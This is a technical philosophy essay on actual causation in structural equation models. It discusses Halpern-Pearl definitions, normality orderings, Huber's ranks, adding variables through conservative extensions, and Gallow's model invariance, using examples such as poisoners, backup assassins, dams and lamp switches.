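The results assume that the model is acyclic and that its variables are singular, so that each combination of values describes one possible course of events. They also assume that one already knows which variables are exogenous. Huber's book draft illustrates this with the boat that stays afloat only if someone throws a person overboard. Ranks that favour the legal worlds support S = 1 − T, where S is the sinking and T the throwing. But they equally support T = 1 − S, on which the sinking determines the throwing. Only the assumption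 that T is exogenous excludes the second equation. The ranks therefore replace the equations but not all the causal information in the model.

### Whether normality affects what would have happened

For Halpern and Hitchcock, normality does not affect which counterfactuals are true, so two people who disagree about what is normal can still agree on every counterfactual. Huber uses the same ranks to represent typicality and to determine which counterfactuals are true. In 2004, Peter Menzies similarly used a system's normal behaviour to evaluate counterfactuals about it.

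If closeness depends on normality, another world can be closer to the actual world than the actual world is to itself, because what actually happened may have been abnormal. In the logic of counterfactuals, philosophers usually assume that this is impossible, but Menzies and Huber both reject that assumption as a general principle.

By Huber's second result, his ranks never conflict with the equations about an intervention that sets particular variables to particular values. Normality makes a difference only for claims to which the equations in their usual form assign no truth value. One example is the claim that there would still have been a fire if there had been no lightning or no match. The equations don't settle it because the supposition doesn't specify which of the two was missing. Huber's ranks make it true, since only one is missing in the closest worlds.

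In a more telling example from the draft, Huber asks whether a household would still buy more than one bottle of wine a week if the government used a tax to make a bottle cost at least a dollar. The philosopher Rachael Briggs has extended the structural equations to suppositions like this one by considering every way of making them true, including a tax of a million dollars a bottle, so on that account the answer is no. On Huber's view, the answer depends on which such taxes are typical, and it may well be yes if typical ones are small. This is surely closer to how people understand the question.

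*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* gives several reasons for keeping the two parts separate anyway. One is that a single ordering may not take less space than equations plus a short list of typical values and exceptions. Another is that one can test equations by intervening on a system, but no experiment can confirm an ordering that reflects social rules and moral norms. The second reason is weaker against Huber, whose ranks represent only what typically happens.

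As an account of counterfactuals, Huber's unified framework has the advantage of covering suppositions that the equations do not. But the Halpern-Pearl definition uses only counterfactuals that set particular variables to particular values, and the equations are enough to evaluate these. Someone who only wants to know what caused what therefore gains little from Huber's framework, and has to accept its treatment of the backup assassin unless extra variables can remove the conflict.

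## Adding variables to restore consistency

When a variable's typical value conflicts with its equation, the equation often describes an unusual arrangement. For example, most poisoners have no backup waiting, and most bodyguards don't stage rescues. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding a variable to represent the unusual arrangement. The modeler can then say that the new variable has an atypical value, instead of saying that the old variable typically violates its equation. Expanding a model in this way is an embedding if the old variables still depend on one another as they did before.

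### The second bodyguard's intentions

In the staged poisoning, the second bodyguard adds poison only after the first has added the antidote (P = A). Halpern and Hitchcock had to treat never adding poison as more typical than obeying this equation. To avoid that exception, they add a variable I for the second bodyguard's intentions:

- I = 0 if they are benign, in which case P = 0 whatever A is
- I = 1 if they are deceitful, in which case P = A
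- I = 2 if they are murderous, in which case P = 1 whatever A is

P now depends on A and I, and survival is still given by VS = max(A, 1 − P). In the actual case I = 1, so the equation for P reduces to P = A, and interventions on the old variables have the same results as before. Higher values of I are less typical, and A is typically 0.

The victim dies only if there is poison and no antidote, so every witness for the antidote has A = 0 and P = 1. The updated definition lets us choose any value for I.

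| I in the witness | Does P obey its equation? | More typical than in the actual world | Less typical than in the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | A | P |
| 2 | yes | A | I |
| 0 | no | A and I | P |

Halpern and Hitchcock consider the first two witnesses. In the first, a bodyguard who only wants to stage a rescue adds poison to an unprotected drink, which violates the equation. In the second, the bodyguard is a murderer, so adding the poison follows the equation, but the intention is less typical. The third witness, in which a well-meaning bodyguard adds poison anyway, is even stranger. All three are more typical than the actual world in one respect and less typical in another, so none is at least as normal as the actual world. The antidote is therefore not a cause of the survival.

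This is the same verdict as before, but the new model reaches it more cleanly, because each world now includes the bodyguard's intentions.

A new variable also adds candidate causes, so one should check that none of them wrongly counts as a cause. The deceitful intention, I = 1, does not become a cause of the survival. The survival depends on I only if we remove the antidote by setting A = 0. AC2(b) then requires the victim to survive when I = 1, A = 0 and P is restored to its actual value, 1, but the victim dies in that case.

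### The backup's readiness

In the fuller model of the backup assassin, the backup's readiness, R, already serves the same purpose. Under the equation B = (1 − A) × R, an unready backup (R = 0) never poisons the drink. When R = 1, the equation reduces to B = 1 − A, as in the simplified model.

Without R, the only witness for the assassin's poison as a cause violated the equation for B. With R, the updated definition also allows the witness with A = 0 and R = 0, which obeys the equations for B and D. This witness is more normal than the actual world because its values of A and R are more typical. The assassin's poison is therefore a cause of the death. AC2(b) holds because the assassin's poison kills the victim whether or not a backup is ready.

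Halpern and Hitchcock remark that it doesn't much matter what one does with R when showing that the assassin's act is a cause. That is true of the updated definition by itself, but if variables typically obey their equations, the verdict depends on having R in the model and being free to change it.

The larger model is not necessarily harder to describe. Under the default rules in *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models*, the smaller model needs two equations, the statement that A is typically 0, and an exception that makes B = 0 typical whatever the value of A. Adding R replaces the exception with the statement that R is typically 0.

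### Pens, rules and dams

The same method works when the typical value of a variable depends on something that has no influence on its actual value. For example, Professor Smith takes a pen whether or not the department chair forbids it, although it is typical not to take one when the chair forbids it. Let O = 1 if Smith obeys departmental rules, and let CP = 1 if the chair forbids faculty members to take pens. The equation for whether Smith takes a pen is then PS = 1 − min(CP, O). In the actual case, CP = 1 and O = 0, so Smith takes one.

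If obeying rules is typical, there is a witness in which Smith is obedient and takes no pen, leaving one for the receptionist. This witness satisfies every equation and is more normal than the actual world, so Smith is a cause of the problem. The assistant's best witness still contains a disobedient Smith, because if Smith were obedient, there would be no problem regardless of what the assistant did. Smith is therefore the better cause, as people judged in the experiment.

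Adding a variable can also make an equation consistent with a requirement, such as the requirement that the receptionist always have a pen left. If we add a variable for whether there is a spare box in the cupboard, pens can remain after the assistant and Smith have each taken one, without violating any equation. The atypical feature of the actual case is then the lack of a spare box.

The example of the dam that holds in a storm is harder to handle. Let S = 1 if the dam can withstand heavy rain and 0 if it can withstand only ordinary rain, and let R = 1 now stand for heavy rain. The equations are H = max(S, 1 − R), where H = 1 if the dam holds, and T = max(1 − R, H), where T = 1 if the town stays dry. The witness for the dam's holding is a world with heavy rain and a weaker dam that breaks, and this world obeys both equations. If weaker dams are typical, the witness is more normal than the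 actual world, so the dam's holding is a cause of the town's staying dry. The dam's holding is not a cause if strong dams are typical, because the witness is then less normal than the actual world.

The new variable removes the conflict with the equation and clarifies what the disagreement is about. But it does not resolve the complaint that dams get less credit where engineers build them well.

### Whether suitable variables always exist

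Suppose that, according to some theory of what is typical, a variable typically violates its equation. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether one can always add variables that reproduce the same ordering of worlds while all the equations are typically obeyed. They conjecture, without proof, that one can always construct such variables formally, but add that nothing guarantees that the variables will correspond to anything present in the situation.

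One general construction adds, for a variable V, a new variable G whose values are all the functions from the values of V's parents to the values of V. The equation for V becomes V = G(parents of V). If V is binary and has one binary parent, G has four possible values, and in both poisoning stories each value corresponds to a kind of person.

| Function of A | The backup, B | The second bodyguard, P |
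|---|---|---|
| always 0 | never poisons the drink (R = 0) | never adds poison (I = 0) |
| same as A | adds poison only if the assassin does | adds poison only after the antidote (I = 1) |
| opposite of A | steps in if the assassin doesn't (R = 1) | adds poison only if there is no antidote |
| always 1 | adds poison in any case | adds poison in any case (I = 2) |

R uses two of the four functions and I uses three. With k binary parents there are 2ᵏ combinations of inputs, and each can lead to 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2ᵏ) functions, which is 16 for two parents and 256 for three.

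With this construction, it is easy to prove one version of the conjecture:

1. Add a function-valued variable for every variable that has parents in the model. In each context, give it the function from the old equation. Interventions on the old variables then have the same results as before.
2. Take any old world, legal or not. Some choice of functions makes it legal in the new model. For example, one can give each new variable the constant function that always returns the value found in that world.
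3. Give every legal new world the place in the ordering that its old values had. Put all illegal new worlds below the legal ones, and rank them among themselves by which equations they violate, with earlier violations counting for more.

In the resulting ordering, worlds that obey the equations for the old variables always rank above worlds that don't. Two old worlds still compare as they did before if we judge each by its most normal counterpart in the new model. The ordering also satisfies the strict constraint that Huber proposed in 2013 if, like him, we make variables without parents exogenous.

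But this proof is too trivial to be of much use. Its third step copies the old ordering regardless of which functions are typical. A world where the drink contains neither poison nor antidote gets the same rank whether the second bodyguard is benign or deceitful, so adding the variables does not explain why one world is more normal than another.

Halpern and Hitchcock's question is about theories of typicality, which suggests a stricter version in which the new ordering should come from typical values of single variables, as it does with I and R. One could still meet this requirement with a trick, by adding a single variable that determines every function and every starting value, and ranking its values by the worlds they lead to. That variable would only list the old worlds in the desired order. So a formal proof of the conjecture matters less than the warning that comes with it.

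Huber's theorems neither prove nor refute the conjecture, because they concern models that already respect the equations. In the forest fire example, he removes a variable, U, rather than adding one, to make the ordering fit. But embeddings would let his theorems cover more models, since a model that violates his constraint could first be replaced with one that satisfies it.

### A problem for the modified definition

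The updated definition permits the witness with R = 0 because it allows R to be set to a value other than its actual one. Halpern's modified definition (2015) requires R and B to keep their actual values, 1 and 0, so the only witness is the world in which the backup is ready but does nothing. That world violates B = (1 − A) × R, just as the witness in the simplified model violated B = 1 − A.

| Version | Best witness for the assassin's poison (A, R, B, D) | Does B obey its equation? | Comparison with the actual world |
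|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes | more normal |
| Updated (2005) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes | more normal |
| Modified (2015) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | no | incomparable |

The last row assumes that B is typical when it satisfies its equation and atypical otherwise. The witness then has a more typical value for A but a less typical one for B, so it is not normal enough for the amended definition, and the assassin's poison is no longer a cause of the death.

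Adding other variables can't help. Suppose X is not a but-for cause, meaning that changing X alone would not have prevented the effect. Under the modified definition, we change X and freeze some other variables at their actual values. If every frozen variable satisfied its equation in the resulting world, freezing them would have made no difference, and changing X alone would have prevented the effect. So at least one frozen variable violates its equation. It can't be a variable like R, whose value comes from the context, because freezing leaves that value unchanged. Every preemption case therefore has only illegal witnesses, however many variables the modeler adds.

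The staged poisoning example doesn't have this problem. The antidote shouldn't count as a cause there, and it doesn't, because the only witness the modified definition allows has I = 1 and is incomparable in normality with the actual world.

The problem is even worse for some ordinary causes than for the assassin's poison. Suppose that lightning and a match start a forest fire, and the fire produces smoke. The fire is a but-for cause of the smoke. Under the modified definition, the witness for this is a world with lightning and a match but no fire and no smoke. It differs from the actual world in typicality only because it violates the equation for fire. That makes the witness strictly less normal than the actual world, so the fire does not count as a cause of the smoke.

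The same happens to any single event that has causes in the model. Changing the event leaves its causes unchanged, so its new value violates its own equation, and nothing else in the witness can correct this. The updated definition avoids the problem by also removing the lightning and the match, which gives a forest with no fire or smoke.

One therefore can't combine the modified definition with both the rule that variables typically obey their equations and the requirement that the witness itself be at least as normal as the actual world. Dropping the rule would bring back the exceptions that the new variables were meant to remove, so it is better to drop the requirement on the witness.

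### Comparing statements instead of worlds

Huber's repair of the amended definition already does this, because it compares the ranks of two statements and ignores the rank of the witness. In the assassin's poison example, we can let W contain only B, which was actually 0. The test is then κ(A = 0 and B = 0) ≤ κ(B = 0), where κ of a statement is the rank of the most normal world in which it is true.

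To see the effect of R, suppose A = 1 and R = 1 each add 1 to a world's rank, violating the equation for D adds 3, and violating the equation for B adds 6. These ranks satisfy Huber's constraint. The table shows the worlds with B = 0 that obey the equation for D.

| A | R | B | D | What happens | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no assassin, no ready backup | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | the assassin acts without a backup | 1 |
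| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | the assassin acts with a backup ready (actual) | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | a ready backup fails to act (witness) | 7 |

The witness ranks far above the actual world, so it fails a direct comparison. But the most normal world with A = 0 and B = 0 is the first one, with rank 0, which is also the lowest rank of any world with B = 0. The test therefore succeeds, and the assassin's poison is a cause of the death. Since B keeps its actual value, the argument also works under the modified definition. Without R, the argument failed because no legal world had both A = 0 and B = 0. Adding R removes the most serious objection to combining Huber's constraint with his definition of actual causation.

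The ranks used in this test must measure normality. Once Huber adds the penalties that turn them into distances for counterfactuals, the actual world has a lower rank than any other, so no alternative could pass.

Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality* includes an alternative treatment that ranks contexts instead of worlds. He judges how normal a statement is by the contexts in which it is true without intervention. For each context where the cause and the effect both occur and the variables in W have the chosen values, there must be a context at least as normal where neither occurs and W has the same values. This comparison involves no illegal worlds, because every context leads to a legal one.

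This treatment also avoids the difficulty, as long as the model includes R. With B frozen at 0, the victim survives without the assassin's poison only in the context with no assassin and no ready backup. That context is more normal than either context in which the assassin poisons the drink, so the poison is a cause. In the simplified model, no context has both A = 0 and B = 0, so the poison is not a cause. The fire also becomes a cause of the smoke, because a quiet forest without smoke is more normal than a burning one. In the staged poisoning, the victim dies without the antidote only if the second bodyguard is a murderer. That context is incomparable with the actual one, so the antidote is still not a cause.

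Comparing statements can also help where no equation is in the way. In Halpern's case of Billy and the hundred doctors, neither of the earlier approaches gave the desired verdicts on both the omissions and the treatment. Huber's test gives all of them under the modified definition, using Halpern's own ranks:

- **Doctor 1's omission:** Hold fixed that Billy is doctor 1's patient. The lowest rank for this is 1, and "doctor 1 treats him" has rank 1 too. The omission is a cause.
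- **Doctor 2's omission:** Hold the same fact fixed. "Doctor 2 treats him" now has rank 3, so the test fails. It also fails if we don't hold this fact fixed, because doctor 2's treating Billy then has rank 1 while the limit is 0.
- **Doctor 1's treatment, when it happens:** Hold nothing fixed. "Doctor 1 doesn't treat him" has rank 0, so the treatment is a cause of the recovery.

The method is still odd in one respect. In the world where the victim survives without the assassin, a ready backup inexplicably does nothing, but the world that makes this supposition normal contains no ready backup. This raises the question of why a different, more normal world should make such a strange one relevant. The best answer seems to be that we hold fixed only the fact that the backup added no poison. This fact is normal, and the world in the first row shows an ordinary way for it to come about.

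### Whether the new variables are real

Halpern and Hitchcock's warning applies particularly to function-valued variables. A doctor would not recognize most of the 65,536 ways in which a headache could depend on four other factors. If the values of G are by definition the ways in which V can depend on its parents, the equation V = G(parents of V) is also true by definition. It then describes no mechanism, and setting G to another value just means replacing the equation. Huber's complaint that nobody had said what U stood for in the forest fire example would also apply to a G with no independent meaning.

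A new variable should meet the same standards as any other. Even if the choice of variables is partly subjective, as Halpern and Hitchcock hold, the equations must still correctly predict the results of interventions. This suggests checking whether there is evidence about the new variable apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, and whether someone could change it without directly changing anything else in the model.

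The variables in the poisoning stories pass both tests. Messages between the bodyguards could reveal that they planned a rescue, and someone could send the backup home before the assassin arrives. Likewise, an engineer can measure a dam's strength in dry weather and reinforce it before a storm. People set up these arrangements and could have set them up differently, so the variable usually stands for something real. The objection is much stronger against the claim that suitable variables always exist than against these examples.

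Even a variable that represents something real may not give the right verdict. Suppose that a guard poisons a condemned prisoner on the morning of his execution. The executioner is ready, as is typical on such days, and would have killed him that afternoon. The equations are the same as for the assassin and the backup, but now R = 1 is typical. In the witness with R = 0, the guard behaves more typically than in the actual world and the executioner less typically. The two worlds are therefore incomparable, and the poison does not count as a cause of the prisoner's death, although the guard surely killed him. Ranking contexts gives the same result. Huber's test makes the poison a cause only if an unready executioner is no more exceptional than a murderous guard.

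The modeler can get the expected answer by going one step further back to add a variable for whether the prison has scheduled an execution that day. On most days it has not. With no execution scheduled, nobody needs to be ready, so there is a legal witness that is more normal than the actual world. This variable is as real as the executioner's readiness, and the method has no rule for deciding which of the two a modeler should stop at.

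## How added variables change what counts as a cause

The case that led to the normality ordering is one in which someone puts an antidote in coffee that nobody poisoned. Adding a variable to the model can settle even this case without appealing to what is normal. But if one new variable can turn a cause into a non-cause, another might turn it back, and the verdict would then depend on when the modeler happened to stop adding variables.

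### Whether the antidote neutralized anything

In the three-variable model, A = 1 if the assassin adds poison, B = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and the victim survives if VS = max(1 − A, B) is 1. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* adds a variable PN for "poison neutralized". The equations become:

- PN = A × B
- VS = max(1 − A, PN)

Survival depends on A and B as before. In the actual case, A = 0, B = 1, PN = 0 and VS = 1.

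The updated definition used to count the antidote as a cause because we could suppose that the assassin had poisoned the coffee. The same attempt now fails:

1. AC2(a) needs a world in which there is no antidote and the victim dies. The victim dies only if A = 1, so A has to go into W with the value 1. Then B = 0 gives PN = 0 and VS = 0, and AC2(a) holds.
2. AC2(b) requires the victim to live when B is back at 1 and A is still 1, even if PN returns to its actual value, 0. But then VS = max(0, 0) = 0, so AC2(b) fails.

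Moving PN into W makes no difference, because AC2(a) would then require PN to be 0, which would result in the same world. The antidote didn't neutralize any poison, which is the only way it could have saved the victim.

The original definition gives the same answer, since its version of AC2(b) also lets PN return to 0. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the absence of poison together formed a cause before PN was added. With PN in the model, the absence of poison is a cause by itself, because the victim would have died if A had been 1 while PN stayed at 0. AC3 then rules out the pair, and the antidote is no longer part of a cause. All three versions therefore give the same result as Huber's repair, which is that the victim lived because nobody poisoned the coffee.

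### A gun that nobody fired

Halpern makes a similar argument about the example by Hopkins and Pearl that led to the 2005 change. A prisoner dies if B fires his gun after A has loaded it, or if C fires a gun that he loaded himself. In the actual case, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots. The model has a variable for each person's act, and D = 1 if the prisoner dies. The equation is D = max(A × B, C), and the actual values are A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 and D = 1.

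C's shot is a but-for cause of the death. A's loading the gun isn't a cause, but it qualifies as one under the 2001 definition. Let W contain B and C, with the values B = 1 and C = 0. With these values, the prisoner dies if A loads the gun and lives if A doesn't. The 2001 version of AC2(b) tests these two changes only together, so the condition holds.

The 2005 version also tests each change separately. If C is 0 and B keeps its actual value, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives even though A has loaded the gun, so AC2(b) fails.

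Halpern instead keeps the 2001 definition and adds a variable, E = A × B, which is 1 if A loads the gun and B fires it. The equation for the death becomes D = max(E, C). The 2001 definition already allows variables on the causal path to be reset to their actual values. When C = 0 and E is reset to its actual value of 0, the prisoner lives, so loading the gun is not a cause.

Halpern proves that if X = x is a cause of Y = y under the 2001 version but not the 2005 one, one can add variables, without changing the relations among the existing ones, so that X = x is no longer a cause under the 2001 version either. The proof removes one witness at a time. It adds a variable N that is 1 exactly when X = x and the variables in W have the witness's values, and it adjusts the equation for Y so that N is a necessary step towards the effect. Resetting N to its actual value, 0, then makes AC2(b) fail.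 The process ends because there are finitely many witnesses.

This would keep the 2001 version's advantage that every cause is a single event. But the variables the proof supplies can be unnatural. In the prisoner's case, N is almost the same as E, except that N is 0 when all three people act, as if C's shot prevented B's gun from firing. Halpern also mentions analyses of software errors in which the program's specification determines the variables, and some of these need the 2005 clause to give the right answer. He leaves open which clause is better. Halpern notes that the modified definition handles the example without extra variables, because C's shot stays fixed and the prisoner dies whatever A does.

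### Two stories about one lamp

The same paper discusses five examples that critics had used against the Halpern-Pearl definition. For each, Halpern tells a second story that has the same equations but calls for a different verdict, then distinguishes the two stories with a better model.

In an example from the philosopher Brad Weslake, three switches, A, B and C, each have the positions −1, 0 and 1. A lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. In the actual case, A = 1 and B = C = −1, so the lamp is on. The updated definition counts A = 1 as a cause, even though A matches neither of the other switches and seems irrelevant. If we move B to 1, the lamp is on when A is 1 but off when A is 0, because all three switches then differ. With A at 1, the lamp also stays on if B returns to −1, so AC2(b) holds. The normality ordering doesn't rule A out, since no position is more normal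 than another.

In Halpern's second story, the lamp is on if at least one position is unused. With three switches and three positions, this happens exactly when two switches share a position, so the equation is the same. But now the lamp is on because no switch is at 0, which is partly because A is at 1, so it seems fair to call A = 1 a cause.

For the first story, Halpern adds three variables, TWO(−1), TWO(0) and TWO(1), each of which is 1 if at least two switches are in that position. For the second, he adds NOT(−1), NOT(0) and NOT(1), each of which is 1 if no switch is in that position. In both models the lamp is on if any of the three new variables is 1.

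| Model | Updated definition | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| No added variables | A = 1 is a cause | A = 1 is not a cause |
| TWO variables (a shared position) | not a cause | not a cause |
| NOT variables (an unused position) | cause | cause |

Halpern discusses only the updated definition, but the modified one also distinguishes the stories. Without the added variables, A's setting is a cause under the updated definition but not under the modified one. Adding the TWO variables removes that cause under the updated definition, because AC2(b) fails when TWO(1) returns to 0. Adding the NOT variables makes A's setting a cause under the modified definition, because moving A to 0 turns the lamp off if NOT(1) stays at 0.

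Halpern calls these "structuring" variables and accepts that they may have no physical counterpart in the circuit. But he credits Hitchcock with pointing out that adding a variable commits the modeler to being able to intervene on it. TWO(1) therefore has to stand for something that could fail separately from the switches, such as a connection that closes when two of them are at 1. If it meant only that two switches are at 1, it could never be set to 0 while two switches are at 1. Likewise, PN could be 0 even when both poison and antidote are present, if the antidote were stale.

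### Conservative extensions

Without restrictions, a modeler could produce any verdict by adding variables. Suppose Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's arrives. If a modeler adds a variable that copies Billy's throw and lets it shatter the bottle directly, his throw becomes a cause. But this changes the story by giving Billy a way of breaking the bottle that he didn't have before.

Halpern therefore considers only conservative extensions, which make the idea of an embedding precise. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it meets these conditions:

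- M′ has the same exogenous variables as M, and all of M's endogenous variables, possibly with others.
- In every context, for each old endogenous variable X and every way of setting the other old endogenous variables, X gets the same value in M′ as in M.

So every formula [Y = y]φ about old variables is true in M′ exactly when it is true in M. Halpern compares the new variables to details that become visible through a better magnifying glass. The models with PN, E and the lamp's extra variables are all conservative extensions of the smaller models.

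### A verdict that keeps changing

Halpern proves that, even when each model in an infinite sequence is a conservative extension of the one before, the same event can alternate between being a cause and not being a cause of the same effect. His proof uses a series of potential assassins, and the table shows one way to write out the first steps. In the actual context, the bodyguard has added the antidote (B = 1) and no assassin adds poison.

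| Model | Added variable | Equation for survival | Is the antidote a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | VS = 1, whatever B is | no |
| 1 | A₁, first assassin adds poison | max(1 − A₁, B) | yes |
| 2 | N₁ = A₁ × B, antidote neutralizes that poison | max(1 − A₁, N₁) | no |
| 3 | A₂, second assassin adds poison | min(max(1 − A₁, N₁), max(1 − A₂, B)) | yes |
| 4 | N₂ = A₂ × B, antidote neutralizes that poison | min(max(1 − A₁, N₁), max(1 − A₂, N₂)) | no |

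(The equation in model 0 holds for the actual context. In other contexts, the exogenous variables may supply poison.)

Models 1 and 2 are the familiar ones. In model 3, we can suppose that the second assassin poisoned the coffee, so the victim lives with the antidote and dies without it. Returning N₁ to 0 doesn't change the outcome, because the first assassin added no poison and the model has no variable for whether the antidote neutralizes the second poison. AC2(b) therefore holds. Model 4 adds that variable, and AC2(b) fails again. Adding a third assassin repeats the pattern.

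Halpern's proof is for the updated definition, but the sequence in the table also works for the original one. Under the modified definition, the antidote is never a cause by itself, but it alternates between being part of a cause and not being part of one.

The sequence also shows that adding PN, the remedy for the antidote case, stops the antidote from counting as a cause only until the model includes another possible poisoner. A modeler could prevent this by defining PN to record whether the antidote neutralizes any poison, whoever added it, but would have to think of that in advance.

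Halpern finds the result disconcerting but doesn't regard it as a problem. A child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. The child's causal judgments should then change. He thinks few further features will matter in practice, except in highly abnormal circumstances, because people would probably have noticed them sooner.

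### When normality stops the changes

That last remark leads to a second theorem, which concerns the updated definition with the amended AC2(a), under which a witness must be at least as normal as the actual world. Suppose that X = x is a single event and not a cause of φ in M. It is still not a cause in M′ if three conditions hold:

1. M′ is a conservative extension of M.
2. For any world that results from setting old variables, M and M′ agree on whether it is at least as normal as the actual world.
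3. M′ respects the equations for every new variable. If a new variable has a value in some world other than the one its equation gives in the actual context, that world is not at least as normal as the actual world. It may be less normal or incomparable.

To see why, suppose X = x had a witness in M′. The new variables in W must have the values their equations give, or the witness wouldn't be normal enough. But then setting them changes nothing, so one can leave them out of W. The rest of the witness uses only old variables, so X = x would already be a cause in M. This step relies on the 2005 version of AC2(b), which tests every subset of W.

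A single event can therefore stop being a cause but can't become one again. In the assassin sequence, the equation for A₂ gives 0 in the actual context, so a world where the second assassin adds poison isn't normal enough to be a witness. Under the normality ordering, the antidote never becomes a cause.

When variables are added, a conjunction of events can change status one more time than a single event can. It can go from non-cause to cause and back to non-cause, but Halpern proves that it can't go from cause to non-cause and back to cause. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote, and adding a variable stops one scanner's reading from being a cause of a candidate's victory. AC3 then no longer rules out the two readings together, so they become a cause. Adding a further variable stops them from being a cause.

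Halpern admits that the third condition is demanding. It applies even to variables set directly by the context, so it treats their actual values as normal. This is reasonable for an assassin who adds no poison. Halpern suggests making it more reasonable by giving each assassin's variable a third value, meaning the assassin is absent, and treating that value as the normal one.

Suppose a model of the forest fire has variables for the lightning and the fire but leaves an arsonist's match to the exogenous variables. If lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, the forest would burn even without the lightning, so the lightning is not a cause. Adding a variable for the match makes the lightning a cause, because we can now consider the forest with neither. This is consistent with the theorem, whose third condition fails because dropped matches are atypical. The theorem also doesn't cover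 the variable for the backup assassin's readiness, which rescued the verdict on the assassin's poison because having a backup is unusual. Halpern defends the condition on the grounds that the variables people leave out usually have their expected values, which is why nobody noticed them. The theorem therefore ensures that adding irrelevant details won't change a verdict, but discovering something unusual still can.

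Under the modified definition, the new variables in a conservative extension can add single-event causes but never remove them. Neither of Halpern's theorems covers this definition, but the definition of a conservative extension explains why existing causes remain. If X = x is a cause in a model M, then changing X while holding some of M's other variables at their actual values prevents the effect. This also holds in any conservative extension M′, so X = x is still a cause there.

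| Definition | How conservative extensions can change the verdict on a single event |
|---|---|
| Updated | back and forth without end |
| Updated, with normality and Halpern's three conditions | only from cause to non-cause |
| Modified | only from non-cause to cause |
| Modified, with normality and the same three conditions | not at all |

The last row combines the previous argument with Halpern's, but it is not a recommendation. Suppose a model of the backup assassin contains only the assassin's act, the backup's readiness and the death. The modified definition doesn't count the assassin's act as a cause by itself, because the backup would have killed the victim anyway. Adding a variable for what the backup did should correct this, and without normality it does. Under the three conditions, the verdict stays wrong even with the new variable, because they exclude the only witness that would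 make the act a cause, in which the backup is ready but fails to act.

### What makes a choice of variables reasonable

Adding a variable sometimes improves the verdict, so a modeler needs reasons for including one variable and not another. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that some sets of variables have no well-defined equations, which counts against using them. For instance, if a variable is 1 when somebody puts something in the coffee, setting it to 1 has no definite effect on the victim, because the substance could be poison or antidote.

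The requirement that the equations be correct excludes more models than one might expect. Ned Hall gave an example in which a poor choice of variables leads to a bad verdict, and Halpern turns it into a story about an opinion poll. Alice reports that Betty prefers the Democrats (A = 1), and David reports the same about Edward (D = 1). Betty's record copies Alice's report, so David's report has no effect on it. If A is replaced with X, which is 1 if the two reports agree and 0 otherwise, Betty's record shows a preference for the Democrats exactly when X = D. Changing D while holding X at 1 then changes her record, so David's report counts as a cause of it in the new model.

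Hall calls this "plainly silly". Halpern replies that the verdict is right for another story, in which nobody asks Betty and the pollsters learn only that she and Edward agree. That is true, but a simpler reply is that the model with X is not a correct model of the first story. If David had reported something else in that story, Betty's record would have stayed the same, but in the model it changes.

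Other modeling choices pass this test and still affect the verdict. Livengood imagines a Republican landslide in which Jack and Jill both stay at home. Jack would normally vote Republican and Jill Democrat. The updated definition counts both abstentions as causes of the victory, because it lets us suppose that enough other voters switched sides to make one vote decisive. If the modeler makes people's preferences exogenous, so that the only endogenous choice is whether to vote, only Jill's abstention is a cause. Halpern finds this somewhat draconian, because a preference has to be either completely fixed or completely open. He thinks it is more natural to use normality and treat a Democratic vote as highly abnormal for Jack.

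Halpern's main advice in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* is to include variables that describe the mechanism, particularly when the effect can come about in more than one way. PN, E and the lamp variables all do this. He calls the advice a heuristic rather than a recipe, and several models of the same story may follow it. For example, to express that Suzy's rock arrived first, one can add a variable for each rock hitting the bottle, or a series of variables for whether the bottle has shattered at each moment. Both models give the right verdict.

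### Gallow's model-invariant theory

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow wants a theory whose verdicts don't depend on such choices. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, proposes a requirement called Model Invariance: any two correct models that contain variables for both the cause and the effect must agree on whether one caused the other. Two further principles say when removing a variable leaves a correct model correct:

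- **Exogenous Reduction:** one may replace an exogenous variable with its actual value.
- **Endogenous Reduction:** one may remove an endogenous variable that has a single parent and at most one child, by substituting its equation into the child's. The parent must not also be a direct parent of the child.

In both cases, every remaining equation must still be able to produce all the values of its variable. Gallow calls a variable that one can remove in this way inessential. (Gallow, like Huber, treats variables without parents in the model as exogenous.)

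The Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't meet these requirements, as the example of the assassin with a ready backup shows. The equations are T = A, B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(T, B), where T is 1 if the assassin's poison reaches the victim and R is the backup's readiness. Replacing R with its actual value, 1, gives B = 1 − A. B now has one parent and one child, so we can remove it too, which leaves T = A and D = max(T, 1 − A). Then the victim dies whenever A = 0, whatever T is. Every version of the definition relied on holding B at 0 to count the assassin's poison as a cause, so none can count it once B is removed.

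Gallow avoids relying on B by looking at one equation at a time. In the equation D = max(T, 1 − A), with A at its actual value of 1, the death depends on T. T in turn depends on A. Gallow counts such a chain of dependences as causation if it meets certain conditions, one of which is that the alternatives along the chain match. If a dog bites Michael's right hand and he hails a taxi with his left, the taxi stops because he hails it instead of not hailing it. But the bite only makes him use his left hand instead of his right, so it doesn't cause the taxi to stop.

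This partly answers the worry about the modeler. In the assassin sequence, the second assassin's variable, A₂, is inessential in model 3 because replacing it with 0 gives model 2. Under a model-invariant theory, therefore, adding another harmless assassin to the model can't make the antidote a cause again.

But invariance doesn't settle whether to include neutralization. The neutralization variable, PN, has two parents, poison and antidote, so it isn't inessential, and Gallow's principles don't require the models with and without it to agree. Gallow rejects a similar simplification of a preemption case as incorrect, because the simplified model represents two causes as working along separate paths when the paths meet. One could object to the three-variable model of the antidote on the same grounds, since the antidote affects survival only by acting on the poison. The dispute would then be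 about which model is correct, and that is easier to argue about than which is more natural.

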